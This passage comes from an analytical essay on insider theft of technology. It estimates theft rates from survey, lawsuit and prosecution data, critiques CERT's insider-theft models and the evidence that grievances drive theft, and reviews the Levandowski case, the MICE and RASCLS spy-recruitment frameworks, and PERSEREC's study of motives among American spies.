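With the middle value of d, r is 600 / (10,000,000 × 1 × 0.05), or 0.12%. That is 12 thefts a year for every 10,000 technology workers, or 12,000 nationwide. The high value of d gives 2.4 per 10,000 and the low value gives 60. The estimate varies by a factor of 25 because of d alone, and better counts of lawsuits would not narrow that range.

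### How the definition changes the answer

In the 2009 survey, 59% of leavers kept company information. If one in five staff leave each year, about 12% of all staff, or 1,200 per 10,000, take company information with them each year. Counting every such case as theft, even if only one file was kept, gives a rate 100 times the middle estimate for theft of secrets worth suing over.

The survey's rate is much closer to the rate of lawsuits if we count only source code. About 1.8% of all the leavers kept source code, or about 35 per 10,000 staff a year, while suits over technology run at about 0.6 per 10,000. If all the code they kept had been worth suing over, d would be 0.6 / 35, or a little under 2%. Much of it was probably worthless to anyone else, so d should be higher for serious thefts. The comparison is rough because it compares 17 people in 2009 with lawsuits in 2025, but it gives some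 reason to think that the high value of 25% is too optimistic.

The 2005 survey of businesses also gives a rough upper limit on how many thefts employers notice, about four a year per 10,000 staff. The respondents included 1,893 businesses with at least 1,000 employees and 2,894 with between 100 and 999, so they employed at least 2.2 million people. They reported 607 thefts of intellectual property, and the limit allows for the fact that about a fifth of the victims gave no number. The real rate was probably well below four, because many of the large companies had far more than 1,000 employees.

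Theft for a foreign state is much rarer among known cases. Prosecutors charged 49 defendants with economic espionage in the Act's first 25 years, or about two a year. With the same ten million workers and the middle value of d, the formula gives 49 / (10,000,000 × 25 × 0.05), or about four per million workers a year. The high and low values of d give 0.8 and 20 per million.

There is little reason to expect d to be the same here as for lawsuits. It would be higher because the FBI puts more effort into these cases than a typical employer puts into investigating a departing programmer, but lower if an intelligence service helps the insider avoid detection. The count of 49 is also uncertain, since prosecutors may choose the simpler charge and not everyone they charge is guilty.

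A company could estimate its own detection share by examining the devices of a random sample of departing employees and counting how many of the thefts it found had escaped its usual monitoring. This would replace the least certain number in the formula with a measurement for copied files, though it would still miss anyone who photographed a screen or remembered a design.

### When there is only one known case

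Chance has little effect on the result when K is in the hundreds, but it has a large effect when K is one or two, as it often is for a single company.

Suppose a company has 2,000 engineers and has discovered one theft in five years, or one known case in 10,000 staff-years. With the same staff and security, it could easily have discovered none, or three. The quantity to estimate is the expected count, which is the average number of discoveries if the same five years could be repeated many times.

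Statisticians usually describe rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If the expected count is λ, the chance of no known cases is e^−λ and the chance of exactly one is λe^−λ. The 95% interval runs between two extremes:

- At the lower end, λ is so small that even one case would be a surprise. The chance of one or more is 2.5% when 1 − e^−λ = 0.025, which gives λ of about 0.03.
- At the upper end, λ is so large that it would be surprising to find only one. The chance of one or none is 2.5% when e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.025, which gives λ of about 5.6.

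One known case is therefore compatible with an expected count anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6, a roughly 200-fold range. Having no known cases is compatible with an expected count of up to about 3.7, so discovering a first thief is only weak evidence that a company's staff are less trustworthy than those of other companies.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in the count. To estimate all thefts, including the undiscovered ones, the company must still divide by d. If d is between 1% and 25%, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 560 thefts a year per 10,000 engineers. Any AI company with a single public case faces the same difficulty.

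The interval for the 49 defendants charged with economic espionage is much narrower, at about 36 to 65. It should be wider, because prosecutors often charge several members of one conspiracy together, and the cases against them are not independent.

### Rates by definition

In the table, "measured" means someone counted it or asked about it directly, "inferred" means the rate combines a measurement with at least one assumption, and "assumed" means the result depends mainly on a chosen value of d. Rates are per 10,000 staff a year except in the first row.

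| What counts | Rate | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaver keeps any company information | 5,900 per 10,000 leavers | Ponemon Institute, 945 US leavers | Measured, from what people admitted |
| A member of staff leaves with any company information | about 1,200 | The same survey, if one in five staff leave each year | Inferred |
| A member of staff leaves with source code | about 35 | The same survey; about 17 people | Inferred |
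| An employer notices a theft of intellectual property | at most about 4 | Rantala, with a minimum estimate of staff numbers | Inferred |
| An owner sues an insider over technology | about 0.6 | Federal suits in 2025, if half concern technology | Inferred |
| An insider steals technology worth suing over, noticed or not | 12 (range 2.4 to 60) | The row above, with d at 5% (range 25% to 1%) | Assumed |
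| Prosecutors charge someone with economic espionage | about 0.002 | 49 defendants in 25 years, with ten million staff | Inferred |
| An insider steals technology for a foreign state, noticed or not | 0.04 (range 0.008 to 0.2) | The row above, with d at 5% (range 25% to 1%) | Assumed |

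## Taking an employer's work to a new job or start-up

Few of the technology thieves in CERT's files meant to sell what they took. Most wanted a business advantage. They took the material to a new employer, used it to start a competing company or gave it to a foreign company or government. CERT's researchers had expected most of them to be after money and were "very wrong about that", according to *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*, a chapter on InformIT from a book by CERT staff.

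Money is usually part of the motive. An engineer who starts a company with stolen source code presumably hopes to get rich, and Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2009) accept in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage* that such thefts may ultimately be about money. But someone who takes files to a new job can use them without having to find a buyer or accept a payment that an investigator could trace.

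### CERT's 48 cases

*A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) gives the most detailed account of these thefts. It covers 48 cases that took place in the United States, were prosecuted there and left enough of a record to reconstruct what had happened. Insiders took software or source code in 31% of the cases, product information such as designs or formulas in another 31%, and customer lists or data in 15%. At the time of the theft, 65% of the insiders had already accepted a job elsewhere or started a competing company.

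The team sorted the cases into two patterns after long group discussions, and says other researchers might reasonably sort them differently. It classed 27 as "entitled independents", insiders who act mainly alone and take work to a new job or side business. The other 21 fitted the "ambitious leader" pattern, in which someone recruits or steers insiders to steal for a larger plan.

The team also warns that nobody can generalise the findings "with any degree of confidence" to similar cases. Prosecutors had chosen all 48 cases, and the sample is so small that one more case would move a percentage by about four points among the entitled independents and about five among the ambitious leaders.

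The team described each pattern using system dynamics, which maps how causes feed back on one another. In a reinforcing loop, a change makes itself larger, as when a person who invests in a project grows more attached to it and so invests more. In a balancing loop, something limits the change, such as fear of getting caught. The diagrams show the team's interpretation of the cases. The team did not test them on other cases, and thought such a test would need richer data.

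### The entitled independent

Of the insiders in the 48 cases, 92% were men. In the model, theft starts with an employee who joins a company wanting to contribute, spends months or years on a product and comes to think of it as partly his own. That feeling grows as he puts more into the product, and praise can strengthen it further. One of the researchers met an employee at serious risk of stealing who had heard from others that his efforts had saved the company "millions of dollars".

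The company may then refuse him a raise, a promotion or a relocation, or threaten layoffs. He becomes dissatisfied and less loyal, and looks for another job. A competitor may also approach him before he starts looking. Once he plans to leave, he has a use for the company's files, and his grievance and sense of ownership make him more willing to take them.

The theft needs little preparation. About three-quarters of the entitled independents stole material from their own area of work, and most had permission to open it. Just over half stole within a month of resigning. Only 22% took explicit steps to deceive their employer. For example, one man told a colleague about his new job at a competitor, then told his manager that he had no job lined up.

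Moore and colleagues think so few of these employees lied because they believed the work was theirs and saw nothing to hide. A simpler explanation is that employees may see no need for a cover story, since surveys of departing staff found that most employers don't check what leavers take. Another is that prosecutors are less likely to have caught the people who lied well.

About a third of the 27 entitled independents used the information to get a new job or to help a new employer. Another 37% had no specific plan and took it in case they ever needed it. People without a plan are probably more common among all thieves than in this group, because prosecutors must prove an intent to benefit someone other than the owner.

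### How strong the evidence for entitlement is

A few insiders clearly felt entitled. One copied and marketed his employer's most important software, then wrote a long manuscript declaring his innocence and accusing everyone at his trial of lying. Another lost his job and then broke into his former employer's office to see how far the company had got with a product he had helped to develop.

For the rest, the team had to infer feelings from facts in the files. It reports that 60% of the entitled independents stole something they had at least partly developed, or had signed an agreement that gave the employer ownership of their work. A signed agreement is weak evidence that someone thought the work was his, because it told him in writing that it was not. Only 37% had helped to develop what they stole, and the percentages imply that about five of the 27 had done so and also signed an agreement.

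The comparison between the two patterns also gives no support to the idea that ownership is what sets entitled independents apart. Moore and colleagues conclude that entitled independents are more likely than ambitious leaders to steal work they helped to create, but their own table gives 37% for entitled independents and 62% for ambitious leaders. With so few cases, the gap may be chance.

A sense of ownership may also be too common to explain why particular people steal. The model assumes that the insider is predisposed to feel entitled and that his co-workers are not. But in a Symantec survey, reported in Out-Law News' *Survey reveals misconceptions over workplace IP ownership and rights*, 42% of employees saw nothing wrong with a developer reusing source code written for a previous company. More than half thought that a company is not harmed when a departing employee takes its data. If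 so many people hold these views, entitlement helps more to explain why taking work seems acceptable than to predict who will take it.

The model's percentages are unstable. Between the 2009 version, which used 35 cases, and the 2011 version, which used 48, the share of entitled independents who had expressed dissatisfaction fell from 39% to 33%. The share who had taken material just in case fell from 44% to 37%, and the share who had helped to develop what they took fell from about half to 37%.

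### The ambitious leader

The leader in an ambitious-leader theft may work inside the company or outside it. In one case, the head of a securities firm's public finance department had his employees collect documents for a competitor. Over one weekend he submitted resignation letters for himself and all of them, and the group started at the competitor the following week. In 52% of ambitious-leader cases, the insider had specific plans to build a competing product or win over the victim's clients. In 38% the insider was helping a competitor they were about to join, and in 10% the insider sold the information.

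The group's name can be misleading, because some of these cases may have had no leader in the ordinary sense. CERT put all 12 thefts for a foreign company or government in this group, and treated a wish to help a foreign country as an implicit form of recruitment. Across all 48 cases, only 19% of insiders worked with another insider, and people outside the company actively recruited 25%.

These thefts typically begin with a plan. In 43% of the cases, the insider was setting up a new business, and in 43% the insider was coordinating with a competitor. Plans like these require more material than one person's job usually covers. In just over half the cases, the main insider was allowed to see only part of what the group wanted.

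The insider then tries to gain more access. One woman asked her supervisor to assign her to a special project with highly sensitive information, a few weeks before she left the country with a company laptop and many documents. More often, the insider recruits colleagues who have access to the parts the insider can't reach. Dividing access among staff makes the theft harder because the insider needs more accomplices, any of whom might talk.

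In 43% of the ambitious-leader cases, the insider used explicit deception to keep the plan secret. Nearly all the ambitious leaders who had signed an ownership agreement deceived their employer. Moore and colleagues suggest that thieves may hide what they are doing because the company has made its concern about theft clear. The entitled independents don't fit this explanation, since 11 of them had signed agreements and at most six used any deception.

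Agreements may still affect people who never steal, who are absent from the CERT cases. *Should I Keep a Secret?*, a study based on interviews with 111 employees of two high-tech organisations, found that familiarity with the employer's protection procedures influenced how obliged staff felt to protect its secrets.

Finally, people become more committed to the theft as they put more effort into it. Moore and colleagues attribute this to the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it. They say they can't be sure the effect operated in these cases, but one case fits well. A woman looking for a new job met someone online who falsely claimed to own a competing business. She was reluctant at first to send him her employer's information, but she sent more and more as the apparent friendship grew and he kept asking.

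A recruit who wants to stop has reasons to continue besides the sunk-cost effect. Colleagues may depend on her part of the plan, she already risks the same punishment as they do, and the person who recruited her could threaten to expose her. These pressures also grow with time, so the sunk-cost effect is hard to separate from them.

### How far the two patterns differ

The table gives the number of cases of each kind, with percentages. The case counts follow from Moore and colleagues' percentages.

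| Feature of the case | Entitled independent (27) | Ambitious leader (21) |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of job dissatisfaction | 9 (33%) | 2 (10%) |
| Planning more than a month before leaving | 9 (33%) | 15 (71%) |
| Theft began more than a month before leaving | 5 (19%) | 9 (43%) |
| Theft within a month of resigning | 14 (52%) | 13 (62%) |
| Explicit deception | 6 (22%) | 9 (43%) |
| Helped to develop what they stole | 10 (37%) | 13 (62%) |

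The two groups differ most in planning. If they were really alike, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. But the difference comes partly from the definitions, because the team called a case an ambitious-leader case when someone had a larger plan.

The gap in dissatisfaction is less certain, because chance alone would produce one as wide about 8% of the time. Chance would produce a gap as wide as the one in deception about 20% of the time. The two groups hardly differ in how often they stole in the last month.

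That last month matters for both groups, but less than a reader might conclude from the headline figures. Overall, 56% of the insiders stole something within a month of resigning, so a company that looked only at that month would miss the other 44%. It would also catch some of the ambitious leaders late, since nine of the 21 had started stealing more than a month before they left.

Istari's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, a summary of CERT's later guidance, lists termination and resignation as the two most common stressors before an insider incident of any type. "Stressor" is a doubtful word for a resignation that accompanies a theft of technology. If two-thirds of these insiders already had a new job or a competing company, many of them resigned because of a plan that included the theft, and the stress of leaving does little to explain the theft.

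### The larger CERT collection

Later CERT figures on dissatisfaction are very different. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) covers about 1,100 insiders who committed fraud, sabotage, theft of intellectual property or misuse of access. Most of the cases come from federal criminal courts, and the collection excludes dismissed and settled cases.

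Only 51 of these insiders (4.6%) showed signs of being disgruntled, whereas 23% of those in the 2011 model showed signs of dissatisfaction. Outsiders recruited or induced 14% of the insiders in the larger collection, compared with 25% in the 48 cases.

The larger collection covers several crimes, which explains part of the gap, because someone who sells card numbers need not have any complaint against their employer. But the mix of crimes can't explain all of it. Of the 51 disgruntled insiders, 34 were saboteurs, so at most 17 stole technology. If such theft made up about 22% of the collection, as it did in CERT's database in 2011, there were roughly 250 technology thieves, and at most 7% of them were disgruntled. Even if its share had fallen to a tenth, at most about 15% of the thieves would have been disgruntled.

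The rest of the gap probably comes from how CERT staff recorded the cases. "Disgruntled" is a stronger word than "dissatisfied", so someone who grumbled about a refused promotion might count as dissatisfied but not disgruntled. The team behind the 2011 model also selected cases with plenty of information and discussed them at length, whereas many records in a collection of 1,100 cases must contain little detail. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant took the files and has little reason to describe an argument about pay, so a researcher who finds no mention of a grievance may record that there was none.

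The 23% figure is probably more accurate for the people it covers, because it comes from better files. The 4.6% figure is better evidence of how rarely a grievance appears in an ordinary court record. Neither is a good estimate for technology thieves in general.

In the larger collection, which is more useful on recruitment, competitors recruited or induced only 29 of the insiders. Even if all 29 stole technology, they would be about 12% of the estimated 250 thieves. Many people who take work to a competitor therefore seem to do so on their own initiative. However, a hint during a job interview would not appear in a court file, so the share who had some encouragement is likely to be higher.

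Most insiders also acted alone. Of the roughly 1,100 insiders, 683 had no known accomplice, 238 worked with at least one outsider and 128 with at least one other insider, including some who worked with both.

### Levandowski and Waymo v. Uber

Anthony Levandowski was a founding member of Google's self-driving car project, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets*. The project, known inside Google as Chauffeur, later became the company Waymo. He worked on it from 2009 until he resigned in 2016 to found Otto, a self-driving truck start-up that Uber soon bought.

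Waymo's later lawsuit produced evidence that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had deceived his board to lure Levandowski from Google by buying the start-up for $680 million, according to Fortune's *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google* (2020). Uber was to pay in shares, but the deal never paid out.

Levandowski eventually admitted taking company files. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail* describes how he downloaded thousands of Chauffeur files to his personal laptop while he was preparing to leave. He also took files from a company Google Drive, including a weekly update on the project's status. He knew his employment agreement required him to keep such information confidential, and he took the update intending to use it to benefit himself and Uber.

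The theft surfaced when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email with a drawing of Uber's circuit board for a laser sensor, according to Waymo's complaint, which said the board closely resembled Waymo's own. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, and Uber fired Levandowski that year. The companies settled in early 2018, according to Truckinginfo's *Levandowski Sentenced for Stealing Autonomous Vehicle Documents*.

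William Alsup, the judge in the civil case, had taken the unusual step of recommending a criminal investigation, as Arkansas Online reports. In August 2019 prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets. He pleaded guilty to one count in March 2020, and Alsup sentenced him that August to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

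Levandowski's conduct fits parts of both CERT patterns. He had helped build the project from the start and downloaded files shortly before he left, like an entitled independent. He also had a start-up and a powerful company interested in buying it, which is closer to the ambitious leader. In his admissions, he mentions no refused request or grievance against Google, so the offer from outside seems to have been enough to motivate him.

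The case also shows that a researcher's description of a theft can depend heavily on which document they read. The indictment contains 33 counts, and prosecutors told the court at sentencing about thousands of files. In the plea agreement, Levandowski admitted taking 20 documents but said he intended only one, the weekly update, to benefit someone other than Waymo, according to the law firm Troutman (2020). He and the prosecutors agreed to value that document at $550,000 to $1.5 million, which affected the recommended sentence.

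The plea agreement was negotiated, and both sides had reasons to limit it to one document. Levandowski asked Judge Alsup to reject the "sinister narrative" that he had stolen secrets worth billions to enrich himself and Uber. Alsup called the theft the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen. The agreement establishes that Levandowski stole one trade secret and meant to use it, but not what he intended to do with the rest of what he took.

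### Whether dissatisfaction drives theft

According to *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024), a literature review, researchers often assume that disgruntled employees want revenge and that this leads them to attack. The review also considers whether stress alone might trigger an attack, and whether a personality trait that seems to predict attacks might also help people manage stress and anger.

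The assumption that insiders act out of grievance fits sabotage better than theft. *Insider Threats* (Schneier, 2005) discusses an early study of insiders who used computers to get back at their employers. In 62% of the cases, a negative event at work had triggered most of the insider's actions. Schneier, a security expert, points out that people notice a disrupted network far more readily than a theft. Saboteurs, who tend to have grievances, will therefore make up too large a share of most collections of insider cases.

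To tell whether dissatisfaction makes theft more likely, we also need to know how many honest employees are dissatisfied. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore, Perl and colleagues, 2016) cites two possible estimates: about 45% of US federal employees were not satisfied with their organisation, and Gallup classed about 18% of the workforce as "actively disengaged".

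The choice between them reverses the conclusion. One-third of CERT's entitled independents showed dissatisfaction. If 18% of comparable staff are dissatisfied, a dissatisfied employee is more than twice as likely to steal as a satisfied one:

(0.33 / 0.18) / (0.67 / 0.82) ≈ 2.2

If 45% are dissatisfied, the same calculation gives about 0.6, so a dissatisfied employee would be about 40% less likely to steal than a satisfied one. Neither result is very reliable, because people reveal more dissatisfaction in anonymous surveys than court files record. But the calculation shows that the 33% figure alone is not evidence that dissatisfaction causes theft.

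The 2016 study examined whether companies could reduce insider crime by treating staff better, as well as by monitoring them. It focused on perceived organisational support, which is how far employees believe that their organisation values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly.

The researchers first rated three well-known incidents on a scale from −2 to +2. The insiders felt unsupported in all three, but only one was on bad terms with colleagues. These ratings can't show that feeling unsupported leads to crime, because the researchers had chosen incidents in which the insider was disgruntled.

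They then surveyed people who worked on insider threats and received usable answers from one person at each of 23 organisations. Respondents estimated how often computer-related theft and sabotage happened where they worked, and how well supported staff felt. Where support was one point higher on a five-point scale, misbehaviour was about one point lower (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 2.71). Misbehaviour was also lower where respondents thought the organisation was fairer, but the slope was about a third as steep.

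These results are statistically significant but weak evidence about theft:

- The same person estimated both quantities. Someone who thought poorly of their employer could have given it bad marks for both.
- The questions covered sabotage as well as theft, so sabotage might account for the whole relationship.
- Only 22% of respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates.
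- The cause could run the other way. A company that has suffered several thefts may monitor its staff more closely, and they may feel less supported as a result.

The researchers considered measuring job satisfaction but left it out of the survey because the available questions were too general. They acknowledge that they found only a correlation and that, because of how they recruited respondents, the result can't be applied to other organisations.

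The study also includes a simulation of an organisation with about 1,000 staff. Some employees become dissatisfied, some of those become disgruntled, and 0.2% of the disgruntled ones attack each year, which produces about six incidents in 20 years. The number halves if the employer makes staff slower to become dissatisfied and quicker to recover. But only disgruntled employees can attack in this model, so reducing disgruntlement is bound to reduce attacks. The model doesn't cover an engineer like Levandowski, who had no evident grievance and a very good offer.

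Later work has not settled whether unhappy employees steal more. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, an article by researchers who continued this programme, calls disgruntlement "a common motivator" of theft and relies on the 2016 survey for much of its support. It also describes a 2021 follow-up survey in which practitioners worried that heavy monitoring could damage trust and drive away good staff. Those are sensible reasons to treat employees well, but they have little bearing on whether unhappiness leads to theft.

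The best evidence that grievances are linked to taking an employer's work is still the Ponemon Institute's 2009 survey. Leavers who distrusted their employer were about three times as likely to have kept company information, though this was mostly email lists and memos. A grievance probably makes people more willing to take something, but it is much less certain that it explains the theft of valuable technology. Two-thirds of the entitled independents and nine-tenths of the ambitious leaders showed no sign of a grievance, so an employer who watched only unhappy staff would have missed most of them.

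A better test would compare thieves with similar colleagues who took nothing. The 2016 researchers describe this as the ideal design, but they rejected it because people are unwilling to admit misconduct and could be punished if they did. A company that examined leavers' devices to estimate what share of thefts it detects could avoid that problem. It could compare the results with what the same people had said about their jobs in earlier staff surveys, if they had agreed to that use.

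## Money, ideology, coercion and ego in defence espionage

A spy has to give stolen designs to someone else, usually a foreign government, whereas an engineer who takes them to a new job can use them himself. Intelligence services therefore have a practical interest in who might agree to spy. Their officers sum up the usual reasons as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney, 2014) traces the list to a memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979.

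### MICE and RASCLS

Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* explains how CIA case officers, who recruit and run spies, understand the four motives. Money includes wanting what it can buy, such as a child's education or a way out of the country. An ideological spy may want no pay. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and lived on her government salary. Coercion usually means blackmail over an affair or a crime. Ego includes the desire for excitement, the wish to feel important, and revenge, as with a military officer who has missed a promotion.

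CIA training discourages coercion, according to Burkett, because coerced agents are resentful, do only enough to avoid punishment and may turn on the case officer.

A recruiter who relies on MICE looks for a weakness: debts, disloyal convictions, a guilty secret or injured pride. Burkett thinks this leads officers to see agents as flawed people who need controlling, and to overlook everyone else. He prefers RASCLS, a list of six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's research on persuasion:

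- Reciprocation: people feel obliged to return a favour, so the recruiter helps with a visa or some minor problem.
- Authority: people comply more readily with someone who seems to represent a powerful organisation.
- Scarcity: an offer looks more attractive if it may soon disappear.
- Commitment and consistency: someone who has handed over an internal telephone directory finds it harder to refuse the next request.
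- Liking: people trust those who resemble them and who praise them.
- Social proof: it is reassuring to hear that others have done the same thing safely.

Under RASCLS, almost anyone with access is a possible recruit. A recruiter using MICE would probably leave alone a well-paid engineer with no debts, no politics and no complaint against her employer. One using RASCLS might ask her for a short paper on a harmless subject, pay her well for it, befriend her and slowly ask for more. On this view, returning favours and keeping promises, which most employers value, make her easier to recruit.

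RASCLS is more convincing as advice on persuasion than as an explanation of who spies, because its six principles work on nearly everyone and hardly anyone becomes a spy. Much of the evidence also comes from small requests, which are very different from asking someone to commit a crime that carries a life sentence. In one of Cialdini's stories, a Boy Scout offers him a five-dollar circus ticket and then, as if giving way, sells him two chocolate bars. Burkett applies the principles to espionage by reinterpreting old cases. He suggests, for example, that the Soviet officer Pyotr Popov spied for the CIA partly because his case officer reminded him of his older brother.

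### What moved 209 American spies

Herbig's PERSEREC study of 209 Americans who spied or tried to spy provides a rough check on both lists. Earlier editions covered 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008.

The study includes anyone who was convicted. It also includes people who defected, died or killed themselves before a trial, and people whom the authorities allowed to retire or gave immunity, if there was clear evidence against them. Others in the study pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, often because prosecutors wanted information or didn't want to discuss secrets in open court.

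PERSEREC's staff relied mainly on news reports, books and other public sources to decide which motives each spy had and which was the strongest. Herbig calls these judgments subjective, since nobody interviewed the spies for the study and many spies explain their actions in a flattering way after an arrest.

The table shows each person's strongest motive, by the period in which they began. The number in brackets is how many had no other motive.

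| Strongest motive | 1947–1979 (68 people) | 1980–1989 (74 people) | 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (20) | 47 (26) | 25 (7) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (8) | 13 (3) | 24 (9) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (7) | 5 (2) | 10 (2) |
| Ingratiation | 5 (4) | 7 (1) | 7 (3) |
| Coercion | 5 (4) | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States, so it is broader than ideology. "Ingratiation" means spying to win the favour of a lover, relative, friend or handler, and it is not one of the four MICE motives. Ingratiation was the strongest motive for only 19 people but played some part for a third of those who began spying after 1989.

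Money was the strongest motive for 102 of the 209 spies, or about half, but only 53 spied for money alone. People with more than one motive made up 35% of the earliest group and 67% of the latest. Some of that rise may be due only to fuller records of recent cases.

A spy who sells secrets for money may also have a deeper motive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in 1985 to sell information for $50,000, which he needed to pay his debts. He later explained why the money mattered to him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." Charney, a psychiatrist, interviewed three other spies who had wanted money and concluded that the usual underlying motive is an intolerable sense of failure, especially in men. Three interviews are too few to establish this, but Ames's remark is consistent with it.

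Ames had intended to make a single sale. According to Burkett, a KGB officer, Victor Cherkashin, paid him and then said he could protect Ames better if he knew which Soviet officials might inform on him. Ames wrote down the names of almost every agent the CIA had in the Soviet Union. MICE explains fairly well why Ames went to the embassy, but RASCLS better explains how much he gave away.

Coercion was the strongest motive for five people and played some part in only 11 cases. Herbig attributes this to the two usual threats, harming relatives in communist Eastern Europe and exposing someone as homosexual, losing their force. The count probably misses few coerced spies who were caught, because a defendant who had been blackmailed would have every reason to tell the judge. It does miss people who reported a threat instead of spying.

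### Volunteers and pay

Most of the spies needed no recruiter. The totals below differ because some records are incomplete.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 of 67 | 47 of 74 | 39 of 66 |
| Joined through a foreign intelligence service | 26 of 67 | 15 of 74 | 16 of 66 |
| Joined through a friend or relative | 7 of 67 | 12 of 74 | 11 of 66 |
| Received no payment | 19 of 54 | 41 of 68 | 34 of 50 |
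| Received $10,000 or more | 25 of 54 | 13 of 68 | 12 of 50 |

Foreign intelligence services recruited just over a quarter of the spies. MICE and RASCLS are guides for recruiters, so they apply most directly to that quarter. Training a company's staff only to recognise a suspicious approach would do nothing about the 58% who made the approach themselves, often by telephoning or walking into an embassy.

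Spying paid badly, and the four people who made $1 million or more all started before 1990. The share of spies who received nothing grew. About half of the 94 unpaid spies were caught before they could hand anything over, so the growth doesn't mean that spies became less interested in money. Another quarter acted out of conviction and didn't ask for payment.

### From money to divided loyalties

Herbig's summary overstates the decline of money as a motive. It describes money as a motive for 28% of those who began spying after 1989, down from 41% and 45% in the two earlier periods. Those figures are shares of all the motives recorded, and many people had several. Money was a motive for 60% of the people in the earliest group, 78% of those who began in the 1980s and 55% of those in the latest group.

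The 1980s were the unusual period, when many young servicemen tried to sell secrets and often failed. The share of spies whose strongest motive was money then fell back to 37%, not far below the 44% of the early Cold War, and the groups are small enough that chance could explain the difference. Burkett's figures on money come from Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008) and stop in 1989, so they show only the rise.

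Divided loyalties became more common. They were the strongest motive for 22% of the earliest group, 18% in the 1980s and more than a third after that. Herbig suggests that travel and the internet help people keep up foreign ties, and that more people with such ties now hold sensitive jobs. The Soviet Union and its allies were the intended recipients in 83% of the early attempts and 13% of the recent ones, while China and Cuba became more important.

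A third reason is that the study came to include more kinds of offence. Classic espionage, which means passing national defence information to a foreign government, accounts for about 95% of the people in the first two periods and 78% in the last. The rest include leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export controls. One was John Reece Roth, a 72-year-old physics professor in Tennessee, who let Chinese and Iranian graduate students work on an Air Force drone contract despite warnings that this was illegal.

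About 15 of the 67 recent offenders fall outside classic espionage, and including them could explain much of the increase in divided loyalties as a motive. If divided loyalties were the strongest motive for all 15, they would be the strongest motive for only nine of the other 52, or 17%, which is no higher than in the 1980s. That assumption is extreme, and some of the increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

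Divided loyalties motivated people born in the United States as well as immigrants. Of the 30 recent offenders with any such motive, 13 were born in the United States and 17 were naturalised citizens. The study has no figures for naturalised citizens who held similar jobs and never spied, so it cannot show how likely naturalised citizens were to spy.

Later evidence from Europe again suggests that money is an important motive. The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 cases in 20 countries that ended in convictions, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI espionage in Europe becomes more complex*. Russia was behind two-thirds of them. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that more than half of the convicted spies received money, compared with about a third of recent American spies for whom this is known. Røseth, a researcher quoted in the article, thinks money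 and excitement matter most and ideology less, partly because Russia has little political appeal. Some of the spies had been coerced, often with threats. Motives therefore seem to depend on which country is recruiting and whom it can reach, so a trend among Americans may not hold elsewhere.

### Four defence cases

Only 30 of the 209 people in the study worked for government contractors, though their share rose from 12% in the earliest group to 21% in the latest. The four men below all worked on American weapons or military plans, three of them for private companies. None of the four was coerced, and coercion was not the strongest motive of anyone in the study who began spying after 1979.

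Gregg Bergersen, who analysed weapons sales at the Pentagon, passed secrets for money. He hoped to retire into a well-paid consulting job. In 2006 he met Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans furniture importer who was secretly collecting information for China. Kuo said he was starting a defence consultancy in Taiwan and would need partners. He took Bergersen to restaurants and paid for his gambling in Las Vegas, then asked for documents. An FBI camera hidden in a rental car recorded Kuo putting a bundle of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket while Bergersen worried aloud about going to jail. Bergersen still let Kuo copy parts of a classified report, believing it would go to Taiwan.

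Herbig lists money as Bergersen's first motive, followed by a wish to please Kuo, his generous friend, and the hope of a better career. Kuo did favours first and made small requests before large ones, which closely matches Burkett's list. Bergersen was sentenced to four years and nine months in prison.

Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Boeing, is an example of divided loyalties. He took company documents on defence systems, sent material to China and gave presentations there based on it. He kept piles of the documents throughout his home. After he was sentenced for economic espionage, his wife told a journalist, "I'm Chinese, I'm American," and asked why anyone should make it a confrontation.

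Other spies with divided loyalties have described their actions as help. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army weapons centre, took about 150 documents home between 1979 and 1985 for an Israeli official to photograph in the basement. He took no money, and told the judge he had thought he was "helping the state of Israel without harming the United States".

Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, took early retirement in 1989. He resented the terms and took classified documents on the Navy's stealth and anti-submarine programmes with him. He later offered them to undercover FBI agents five times, asking for $100,000. Burkett would class Charlton's resentment as ego, but the price suggests he also wanted money. His case starts like those of CERT's entitled independents, but he had no new employer and had to find a buyer.

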